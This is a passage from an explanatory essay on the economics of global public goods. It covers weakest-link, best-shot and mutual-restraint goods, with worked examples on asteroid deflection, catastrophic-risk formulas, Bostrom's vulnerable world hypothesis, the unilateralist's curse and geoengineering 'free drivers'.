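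Suppose each country pays q²/2 to supply q units, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that gets b from each unit of the good then has a stand-alone level of b. If three countries get 2, 5 and 8 per unit, their stand-alone levels are 2, 5 and 8, and they all end up supplying 2. A level of 5 would give the largest total benefit after costs. Moving from 2 to 5 would leave the first country 4.5 worse off and the other two 4.5 and 13.5 better off.

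Caparrós and Finus draw three conclusions about agreements. If all countries are alike, an agreement adds nothing, because each already wants the level that is best for the group. If countries differ and make no payments to one another, no agreement that raises the level is stable. Such an agreement would have to include the country that would choose the lowest level on its own, and that country would do better outside. If members can pay one another, at least one agreement that raises the level is always stable. Whether every country stays in it depends on how interest in the good is distributed among them. These examples apply their test to three countries whose total interest in the good stays the same.

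| Benefit per unit to each country | Level without agreement | Joint gain from moving to 5 | What weak countries gain by leaving | What strong countries lose by leaving | Do all three stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but nothing changes |
| 4, 4, 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 1, 7, 7 | 1 | 24 | 8 | 5 | No |

When the three countries have benefits of 2, 5 and 8, the strongest would lose about 5.6 by leaving, because the other two would settle for a level of 3.5. The weakest would gain 4.5 by leaving. A payment of 5 from the strongest to the weakest therefore keeps both in. The middle country need not pay anything, because the other two would choose a level of 5 even without it. It free rides on the payment instead of on the good, much as donors to the Montreal Protocol did.

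With benefits of 1, 7 and 7, the two strong countries together would lose less by leaving than the weak one would gain, so no payment can hold all three together. But the weak country and one of the strong ones can form a stable pair. They would choose a level of 4, the other strong country would match it, and the three would get 22.5 of the possible gain of 24. Unlike under a sum, outsiders have no reason to do less when members do more. They raise their own contributions too, up to their stand-alone levels.

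An agreement among all countries is most likely to last if most of them want similar, modest amounts of the good and one wants much more and pays the others. But such an agreement often achieves less, as the second and last rows show. Caparrós and Finus find this to be a milder version of Barrett's pattern, in which coalitions tend to be small when the gains from cooperation are large.

Their result for equal countries also assumes that countries reach the best equilibrium without help, which the Texas groups failed to do. An alternative version assumes that provision falls as the number of separate players rises, and that a coalition counts as one player. Equal countries then all join, because each new member reduces the number of separate players. They admit that this follows almost directly from the assumption, but it identifies a possible purpose for a treaty between equals, which is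 to reduce the number of players that have to trust one another.

### Gifts of money and gifts in kind

Gifts of money between contributors can raise the lowest contribution even without an agreement. Simon Vicary's *Transfers and the Weakest Link* (1990) extends Hirshleifer's analysis to such gifts. In the standard model, where the amount of the good is the sum of all contributions, a gift leaves the total unchanged because the donor contributes less and the recipient makes up the difference. Where the lowest contribution determines the amount, as Caparrós and Finus explain in their review of this work, a gift can raise the recipient's contribution and so the good itself, and everyone can be better off if preferences differ enough.

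This method may be expensive, though. Suppose a country with an income of 20 and another with an income of 100 would each spend a tenth of their income on the good if they set its level alone. The poor country supplies 2 units and the rich one matches it. If the rich country gives the poor one 10, the poor country supplies 3 units and spends the other 9 of the transfer on other things. The rich country also supplies one more unit itself, so it pays 11 in total for one more unit of protection.

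The donor could instead supply the poor country's third unit, at a cost of 1. Vicary and Sandler compared such gifts in kind with gifts of money in 2002. The poor country might then cut its own 2 units and let the donor supply those too. Caparrós and Finus observe that gifts in kind effectively turn a weakest-link good into a summation good, which makes free riding possible again. A payment that depends on the recipient reaching the agreed level avoids both problems, as long as the donor can check the result.

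### How weak is the weakest link?

All of this assumes that the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Brooks, whose islander protects himself with a dike around his own land, also doubts most of the other textbook examples. Wartime convoys, which supposedly sailed at the speed of their slowest ship, left ships with engine trouble behind, and the Queen Mary relied on speed to cross most of the Atlantic without an escort. In the First World War an army could lose part of a front without the rest collapsing.

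Separate protection can even be better than a joint effort. If one of the two owners on the island cares very little about floods, Brooks shows that a ring around the other's land can yield more total benefit after costs than a common dike. The cost of managing without a holdout is therefore worth working out before anyone forces him to contribute. Some of the objections are less damaging. Brooks is right that people can enjoy a band's rhythm section even when the guitarist plays badly, but the guitarist still does a lot of harm.

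The band is a weaker-link good, because the other players still count. Arce and Sandler show that free riding can return with such goods. In one of their games, two players each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. Each player's payoff after costs is as follows.

| Own contribution | Other contributes 0 | Other contributes 1 | Other contributes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
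| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

If both players contribute 2, each gets 4, but either could then do better by dropping to 1. If neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are those where one contributes 1 and gets 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. Assurance alone is no longer enough, because a player who is certain the other will contribute 2 has a reason to contribute less. In a second game, where the value of further contributions falls more slowly, both contributing 2 is stable and assurance is again enough.

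For the harder game, Arce and Sandler propose an institution that can advise players but not punish them. It picks one of three outcomes at random, with equal odds: both players contribute 2, the first contributes 2 and the second 1, or the first contributes 1 and the second 2. It then tells each player only their own contribution. A player told to contribute 1 knows the other was told to contribute 2, and can't do better than obey. A player told to contribute 2 doesn't know whether the other will contribute 1 or 2, and expects a payoff of 3.25 from obeying. If both follow the advice, they average 3.67 each, which is more than even the free rider gets without the institution.

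This is clever but fragile. The player told to contribute 2 would also expect 3.25 from contributing 1 or nothing, so gains nothing by obeying. With these three outcomes, any other odds would give some player a reason to disobey. Governments seem unlikely to entrust disease control to such a lottery. In practice, a weaker-link good may need some of the inducements that aggregate-effort goods need, though a single holdout does less harm than it would to a pure weakest-link good.

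### No trust, no means, no wish

Suppose three islanders on Anarchia have dikes that are too low. One expects the neighbours to build nothing and sees no point in building alone. Another wants to build but has no stone. The third owns a good boat and doesn't much mind a flood. The sea comes over all three dikes in the same way, but the islanders need different treatment because their reasons for not building differ.

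The distrustful islander needs to see other dikes going up. Pledges, inspections and published measurements can show him this, and they require only level 1 on the authority scale. It also helps if the islanders build in turn and in the open. Caparrós and Finus note that players who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, reach the best level that all of them will accept. Punishment would probably make him build too, but it would cost more than showing him that the others are building.

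The islander without stone needs stone, or the money to buy it, so threatening him achieves nothing. If his neighbours share the cost, they need a level 2 coalition, mainly to stop one another from leaving the bill to someone else. A neighbour with a great deal to lose may be willing to pay the whole cost, in which case level 0 is enough.

Coercing the boat owner is a serious option, but not the first one. He may build for a fee, like the weakest country in the examples above, or the others may be able to wall off his land. Coercion is reserved for when he refuses any price they can afford and they cannot protect themselves without him. Even then, level 3 sanctions may change his mind before anyone resorts to level 4.

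These cases can be hard to tell apart. In the model of Caparrós and Finus, a country's stand-alone level depends only on the ratio of its benefits to its costs, so a poor country that badly wants the good can look the same as a rich one that hardly cares. One way to find out is to offer assurance first and then help, since a government that turns down both probably doesn't want the good. But the offer of money also tempts governments to feign poverty or indifference, and a country whose contribution is indispensable is especially well placed to do so. Arce and Sandler mention that such misrepresentation is a difficulty whenever countries differ, and they set it aside by assuming identical countries.

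"Weakest link" therefore describes how contributions combine, and does not by itself imply a need for universal enforcement. Eradicating smallpox or polio requires success in every country, but the last country to succeed may have been waiting for vaccine rather than resisting it. The case for coercion is stronger for mutual-restraint goods, where one actor may want to do the harm that everyone else is trying to prevent.

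## Best-shot goods: when one provider is enough

The largest contribution determines how much of a best-shot good everyone gets, so countries that contribute nothing do no harm as long as one country does enough. Smaller contributions add nothing, so having one country supply the good for all is cheapest, but countries may disagree about which one should pay.

### Two countries that each want the other to pay

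Suppose two countries, A and B, can each build a defence that costs the builder 4 and is worth 10 to each country. A second defence adds no benefit. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's.

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| A holds back | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to build, A does better by holding back, because it gets 10 instead of 6. If A expects B to hold back, A does better by building, because it gets 6 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so there are two stable outcomes. In each, one country builds, the other free-rides, and the two get 16 in total.

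Game theorists call this chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but they both crash if neither does. (The match isn't exact. Swerving alone is more embarrassing than swerving together, whereas a country that builds gets 6 either way.)

The worst outcome is that both countries hold back and get nothing. If they can't talk and have no way to tell who should build, each may in effect choose at random. This is an equilibrium only if each builds with 60 percent probability, because holding back then gives a country 6 on average, the same as building. They would have no defence 16 percent of the time and two defences 36 percent of the time.

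More potential suppliers make this worse. With ten identical countries, each has just under a 10 percent chance of building, and the chance that nobody builds rises to 36 percent. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

Talking should help a lot, because once one country has announced that it will build and the others believe it, none has a reason to change its plans. But a country can also announce that it won't build, perhaps by closing its own programme, and so leave another to pay. Whichever country first makes such a refusal believable gets 10 instead of 6.

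### A country that gains enough to pay alone

The contest ends if one country values the defence much more than the other. If the defence is worth only 3 to B, B would lose 1 by building it, so it never will. A knows this, so it builds the defence itself. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to pay its whole cost. He also noticed that small members tend to exploit large ones, as B does here.

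The economist Todd Sandler expects the richest countries to supply most best-shot goods. His examples, according to an Independent Institute review of one of his books, include finding a cure for a plague and recovering a sunken nuclear submarine. Sandler sees a strategic benefit in being poor, because poverty makes it easier to free ride.

However, a country that pays alone usually buys too little, because it counts only its own benefit. Suppose ten countries each value protection at 10, and an interceptor costs 4 and works 70 percent of the time. The first interceptor is worth 7 to the country that buys it. A second raises the chance of success to 91 percent, which is worth only 2.1 to any one country, so no country buys it, even though it is worth 21 to the ten together. A third would be worth 6.3 to the group and a fourth only 1.9, so the group should have three. With only one, this privileged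 group faces a 30 percent chance of failure, which three would reduce to about 3 percent.

Duplicate efforts are therefore not always wasteful. If any attempt may fail, a second one raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Trying several approaches in research has the same benefit when nobody knows which will work.

### Who does the work under each rule

Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares the three aggregators in a model where people work to keep a computer system running. More effort makes the system more likely to work, but each additional unit helps less than the last. Each person weighs the burden of their own effort against their own benefit.

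Suppose a system has a chance of E/(1 + E) of working, where E is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the units of effort Ada and Ben each put in. A working system is worth 4 to Ada and 32 to Ben. A unit of effort costs Ada 1 and Ben 2. If each worked alone, Ada would stop at 1 unit and Ben at 3, because any further effort would cost them more than it was worth.

| Rule | Who works if each decides alone | Chance the system works | Who should work | Chance the system would work |
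|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Ben, 3 units | 75% | Ada, 5 units | 83% |
| Weakest link | Both, 1 unit each at most | 50% | Both, 2.5 units each | 71% |
| Best shot | Ben, 3 units | 75% | Ada, 5 units | 83% |

Varian's general result is that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work under total effort and best shot, while the person with the lowest ratio limits the group's reliability under the weakest-link rule. He also finds that, if costs vary from person to person, larger groups tend to be more reliable under total effort because they are more likely to include someone with a low cost of effort, and less reliable under the weakest-link rule because they are more likely to include someone with a high one.

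The best person to do the work is sometimes not the one who wants it done most. Ada can work at half Ben's cost, but providing 5 units would leave her 4.7 worse off than letting Ben do it. Ben would gain 8.7 from the change, so he could pay her enough to agree. Varian considers a fine instead. If Ada had to pay 32, equal to Ben's loss, whenever the system failed, she would choose to provide 5 units. Under the weakest-link rule, a court would have to set a standard of care and charge only those who fell below it. States have no court that could routinely impose such fines on them, so payment is the more realistic method.

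Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, which is true for Ada and Ben but not for people who are more alike. Suppose instead that a working system is worth 9 to Ada and 10 to Ben, and each unit of effort costs them 1. If Ada supplies 2 units under total effort, Ben adds a little more, and Ada then cuts back until Ben is doing everything. Under best shot, Ben can't add to Ada's work, so he would have to redo all of it to improve on it. He gets 6.7 by leaving the job to her and at most 4.7 by doing it himself, so he leaves it to her. Ben doing all the work is also stable, so they are back in the game of chicken.

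### Free riders in the laboratory

Experimenters had long found less free riding than the standard theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, suggested that one reason was the theory's assumption that contributions always add up. They predicted that people would free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot, with the standard summation rule in between. When players chose in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules. When they chose simultaneously by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

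The two-country game suggests why the order of play matters. If A moves first and doesn't build, B knows it will get 6 if it builds and 0 if it doesn't, so it builds. With sealed bids, B has to guess whether A will build. The game also shows that a lot of free riding need not mean a bad outcome, because when one defence is enough for ten countries, nine of them should contribute nothing.

Identical players have no obvious way to tell which of them should act. Real countries differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose. Cherry, Cotten and Kroll (2013), in *Heterogeneity, Coordination and the Provision of Best-Shot Public Goods*, tested whether such differences help. Players responded strongly to these differences and the results were more efficient, but not always because the players coordinated better. An obvious leader therefore seems to help, but it may not always act, and the others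 may not always leave the job to it.

### Asteroid deflection

Diverting an asteroid is a common example of a best-shot good, used by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* argues that some country will probably supply such a good if it has the means and enough interest to do so alone.

The United States has mostly filled this role. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) cites a National Academy of Sciences report that found no other country then had an active government programme to detect and track dangerous objects. Congress had told NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least a kilometre across, which could cause global destruction. NASA has since reached that goal but missed a 2020 deadline for finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across.

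NASA has also tested deflection. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened the moon's roughly 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. American taxpayers paid most of the mission's roughly $325 million cost. Europe's Hera probe, launched in 2024 to inspect the result, adds to the American effort instead of duplicating it.

A rough calculation shows why one country might pay for all this. Suppose there is a one in ten million chance each year of an impact that would kill everyone. For a country of 340 million people, that averages 34 deaths a year. If its government will spend $10 million to prevent one death, complete protection is worth $340 million a year to that country alone. At the same value per life, it is worth about $8 billion a year to the world. The country can therefore justify a real programme out of self-interest, but a much smaller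 one than the world would want. Marginal Revolution complained in 2009 that spending was far too low, since a person was about as likely to die from an asteroid strike as in a commercial plane crash over a lifetime, yet governments spent far less on preventing asteroid strikes.

Funding is probably easier to agree on than the decision to launch. Avnet (2006) points out in *Threats from Near-Earth Objects and the Collective Action Dilemma* that conclusive evidence of a coming impact may arrive too late for a response. So someone has to decide while the odds are still uncertain, and perhaps low. In February 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent, before further observations brought it down to almost nothing.

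A failed deflection could also hurt a country that was never in danger. Pushing an asteroid moves its predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface, so too weak a push could move the impact from one country to another. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage it does on the ground. It is unclear whether the convention would cover an asteroid that a state had diverted, since the asteroid itself was not launched. Two international groups share observations and plan possible missions, following a United Nations recommendation. Neither can order or forbid a launch, so a country under the asteroid's new path could protest but has no recognised way to stop the mission.

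### Too expensive for anyone alone

Some best-shot goods cost more than they are worth to any single country. Suppose a defence costs 15 and is worth 2 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 5 from it, but no country will build it alone. If each spends 1.5 on its own small project, they spend 15 in total and none of the projects works.

Sandler recommends pooling resources in such cases into one effort large enough to succeed. The countries could set up a joint project or pay whichever of them is best equipped to do the work. But because their payments now add up towards a fixed cost, each country again has a reason to free ride, as with aggregate-effort goods. As in Barrett's treaty model, the coalition is stable only at the smallest size that makes the project worthwhile, which here is eight countries paying 1.875 each.

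Pooling can also fail because a government may prefer a smaller programme of its own to a better one abroad, particularly if the work brings jobs or military knowledge. Each country may then say it supports a single large effort while spending its money on a separate small one.

### Invented but not shared

Deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, whether or not they paid. Many other best-shot goods begin as knowledge, which the inventor can keep secret, patent or sell only to some countries. A provider can also limit the quality of a satellite signal, as the United States did until 2000 by deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one.

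One successful inventor may be enough to create a good but not to get it to everyone. Suppose a medicine costs 20 to invent and then 1 to produce for each country. Of ten countries, the first would pay up to 1, the second up to 2, and so on up to 10. The inventor earns most by charging 6. Five countries buy, which brings in 25 after production costs, enough to cover the invention. The other five go without, though four of them would pay more than it costs to supply them. What a country will pay depends partly on its income, so the countries that go without may need the medicine most.

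If the inventor had to sell at cost, all ten countries could have the medicine, but the inventor would lose the 20 it spent, so it would not have started. The countries could instead buy the rights for 25 and produce the medicine themselves. Compared with a price of 6, the inventor would be no worse off and the countries together would be 10 better off, though they would have to agree on how to split the bill. Seizing the rights would be cheaper this time, but it would discourage the next inventor.

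The same problem can arise with vaccines and AI safety research, where the first organisation to make a discovery may have commercial or military reasons not to share it. Countries that fund the research can help by agreeing beforehand to make their money conditional on access for everyone. Negotiating access afterwards is harder when the owner paid for the work itself.

### Supply, access and consent

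If one country has the means and enough to gain from supplying it, a best-shot good needs only level 0 on the authority scale. Level 1 is enough to settle which of several willing suppliers should act. Pooling money and buying access for poorer countries take a level 2 coalition. Forcing an unwilling owner to share takes level 3 or 4, but within one country the owner's government may be able to do it under existing law.

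It is harder to say how much central authority consent requires. If every state had a right to refuse an asteroid mission, the mission would go ahead only when the most reluctant state agreed, and a best-shot good would become a weakest-link one. Countries could instead agree in advance on how likely an impact must be before a mission starts, who may launch it and who compensates anyone it harms. A state able to launch a mission could still ignore the agreement, and if the asteroid were large enough, most other states would probably approve.

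## Harms that a single actor can cause: counting who must be covered

A single careless laboratory can start a pandemic that affects everybody. Protection against this is a mutual-restraint good, because it lasts only as long as no laboratory starts one. Asteroid deflection, by contrast, needs only one capable country to act.

Mutual-restraint and weakest-link goods can look alike because one failure is enough to ruin either. Their incentives differ, since a country that does too little for a weakest-link good hurts itself, while an actor that breaks restraint may gain.

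Suppose each of ten countries can allow a risky experiment. The experiment is worth 2 to the country that allows it, but has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident in which every country loses 10. If the other nine hold back, a country that goes ahead gains 2 against an expected loss of 1, while the expected loss for all ten countries combined is 10. It therefore goes ahead even if it fully trusts the others to hold back.

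If all ten go ahead, the chance of at least one accident is 65 percent. Each country then gains 2 and loses 6.5 on average, assuming that further accidents do no extra damage. Restraint becomes less attractive as others abandon it. The tenth country's experiment raises the risk only from 61 to 65 percent, which adds about 0.4 to that country's expected loss. A country that would gain just 0.5 therefore holds back if the others do, but not if they all go ahead. Assurance that the others will hold back can persuade that country to do the same, but not one that would gain 2.

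Other actors may not care about the harm, or may want it. Of the three obstacles to a weakest-link good (no trust, no means and no wish), the main one is now usually that the actor does not wish to prevent the harm. The actor may also be a single person, who does not sign treaties or take part in negotiations.

### How the risk adds up

Let p₁ be the chance that the first actor causes the harm in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. The world gets through the year safely only if every actor refrains. If they act independently, the chance that at least one causes the harm is

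P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The table applies this formula to two groups of 200 actors. Covering an actor means preventing it from causing the harm, by whatever method.

| | All 200 have 0.1% | Three have 5%, 197 have 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with nobody covered | 18% | 16% |
| Yearly risk with the three most dangerous covered | 18% | 2% |
| Yearly risk with the 180 most dangerous covered | 2% | 0.2% |
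| Ten-year risk with nobody covered | 86% | 82% |
| Ten-year risk with the three most dangerous covered | 86% | 18% |

The two groups pose nearly the same total risk but need very different amounts of authority. When all 200 actors are equally dangerous, covering any three lowers the yearly risk only from 18.1 to 17.9 percent. Lowering it to 2 percent requires covering 180 of them, which calls for near-universal rules and probably some coercion. When three actors pose most of the risk, a few governments might be able to deal with those three through payments, pressure or force.

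This requires knowing who the three are. If nobody does, covering 100 of the 200 at random still leaves an average risk of about 8 percent. The three may also be the hardest to cover, for example because they are powerful states. There would be fewer actors to control, but each may require level 4 authority.

Sotos (2017) applies the same formula to whole civilisations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. In his model, E actors can each end civilisation, and each has the same chance P of doing so in any year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. He sets E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

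Biotechnology could greatly raise E. Sotos found that almost 180,000 people had each written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If new methods enabled 10,000 people to end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year, the cumulative risk would reach 1 percent after about ten years. The 180,000 figure is a count, but the 10,000 and the one in ten million are guesses.

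*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses this kind of model to argue that a superintelligent machine adds little risk if it is one more actor able to end civilisation in a world where many people already can. If 200 actors each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation, adding another like them raises the yearly risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. But a newcomer with a 5 percent chance would raise it by 4 points, so the conclusion depends on how dangerous the newcomer is compared with everyone else.

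### When the actors move together

The formula assumes that the actors behave independently. In practice, the same war, ideology or equipment fault may affect many of them at once. Suppose that a crisis occurs in one year in a hundred, that each of the 200 equal actors then has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm, and that nobody causes it in other years. Each actor's average chance is still 0.1 percent a year, but the total risk falls from 18 percent to 1 percent because the actors are all dangerous in the same years.

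Partial coverage, however, becomes almost useless. Covering 100 of the 200 leaves the risk at 1 percent, and even covering 180 reduces it only to 0.9 percent, since at least one of the remaining 20 would probably cause the harm in a crisis. With nobody covered, a crisis would lead about 20 actors to cause the harm at the same time, which is far worse than one actor doing so if the damage accumulates. Preventing the crisis or fixing the faulty equipment would be better, because it removes the whole risk without anyone having to control 200 actors.

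Actors can also influence one another. If one state builds a weapon, its rivals may become more likely to build and use their own. Restraining that state then reduces the risk from its rivals too, so the formula understates the value of covering it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or removed all glass, metal and batteries. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, even though almost nobody wants to destroy one.

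The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
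- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

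He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. They match the types of public good fairly well, although he doesn't make the comparison himself.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Mutual restraint among individuals |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive force | Nuclear weapons that give whoever strikes first a safe victory | Mutual restraint among a few states |
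| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Aggregate effort |
| 0 | Responsible people set off a danger they didn't know about | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Research into the danger (best shot), then mutual restraint |

A type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

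Type 2a has few actors to cover, but they are the ones most able to resist. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real example, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful. Type 2b allows more room for failure. Dangerous emissions take years to accumulate, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment.

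Type 0 is different because more authority might not help. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but they had misjudged one of the ingredients and the bomb yielded 15. Bostrom reserves type 0 for accidents of this sort that would devastate civilisation and would happen even if everyone involved were well coordinated. A world government with the same faulty calculation would have allowed the test. One careful research group could warn everyone, but others would still have to refrain from going ahead.

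### Would fewer destroyers help?

One response to type-1 risk is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving this number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, and that it may be about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

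A simplified version shows where his figures could come from. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be destroyers, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, so that it is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. With all 1,000 at large, devastation is certain. With 500, the chance is still 90 percent. If the range covered six orders of magnitude instead of three, and there were a million would-be destroyers, halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 percent.

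Halving the number of actors reduces the risk much more when the total risk is low than when devastation is nearly certain. In the group of 200 equal actors, it cuts the yearly risk from 18 to 9.5 percent. Bostrom's type-1 world in most cases has far more destroyers than are needed to devastate it, so halving their number has little effect. His estimate also leaves out time. In Sotos's model, halving the number of able actors doubles the median survival time, and those extra years could be used to develop a defence.

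### Policing everyone, everywhere

Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world requires both preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would let states stop individuals before they act, including those whom no punishment deters. Global governance would stop states from misusing dangerous technology themselves and would make reluctant governments police their citizens. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, even one state without adequate policing would be unacceptable. This requires level 4 on the authority scale inside every country, and also between countries if any refuse.

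His most extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour and officers investigate it. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, he considers building the capacity in advance without fully using it, though he admits that this makes oppression more likely.

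Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. If one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, there are about 8,000 among 8 billion people. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every would-be destroyer.

Bostrom doesn't claim that universal surveillance or strong global governance would be desirable overall. He says little about their dangers because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objects to this in a 2018 reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new harms. He also warns that extreme cases are a poor basis for law, since it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against those that call for less. And he worries that existing institutions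 handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

Hanson objects that he has seen no data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the lethality of weapons through history and saw no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons required large support teams.

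This is a fair challenge to people who say the danger is already growing, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less, because one invention could break the historical pattern without a gradual rise beforehand. However, a danger with no early signs also leaves little evidence for deciding how much freedom to give up. The hypothesis gives a strong reason to look for protections that work without constant surveillance of everybody, and Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of certain laboratories.

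### The unilateralist's curse

People who mean well can also cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but judge a project differently. If any of them can go ahead alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. One landowner released a few because he thought they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

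The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, so nobody should do it. Each person's estimate of that value has a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty. The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake.

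The decision rule matters a great deal. For five people with errors of this size, the chances are as follows.

| Who decides | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A veto produces the opposite mistake, because the most pessimistic person can block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the curse and mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote does well on both good and bad projects, provided people accept the result.

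Level 1 authority, meaning discussion and shared rules, may be enough for well-meaning people. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. Such an agreement works only if everyone able to do the research takes part, and it would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

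People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. If four people know that any of them could act alone, each can ask whether the project would still look good if the other three had rejected it. If projects' true values and people's errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 1. This rule cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50 to 9 percent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, therefore calls it a mistake to think that the curse applies to all agents as such.

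A more basic objection is that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, relies on this concession. History is a poor guide to irreversible disasters, though, because nobody would have survived to record one that killed everyone. It seems reasonable to accept plenty of unilateral action when society can correct mistakes, but much less when they would be irreversible.

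### The free driver

The curse comes from different estimates of the same value, but countries may also disagree because they want different outcomes. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies this problem in solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The paper cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which even a country with a medium-sized economy could pay.

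At that price, the country that wants the most cooling can supply it, and everyone else has to live with the result. Weitzman calls that country the free driver, and its actions replace free riding as the main problem. As with a best-shot good, the largest contribution determines the outcome, but here the extra cooling harms countries that wanted less. Weitzman assumes other countries can't easily reverse the cooling.

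Suppose five countries of equal size want cooling levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Following Weitzman's proposal, assume that a country loses 0.75 for each unit of cooling above the level it wants and 0.25 for each unit below, because too much cooling may be more dangerous than too little.

| Level of cooling | Total loss to the five countries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 |
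| 10 | 22.5 |

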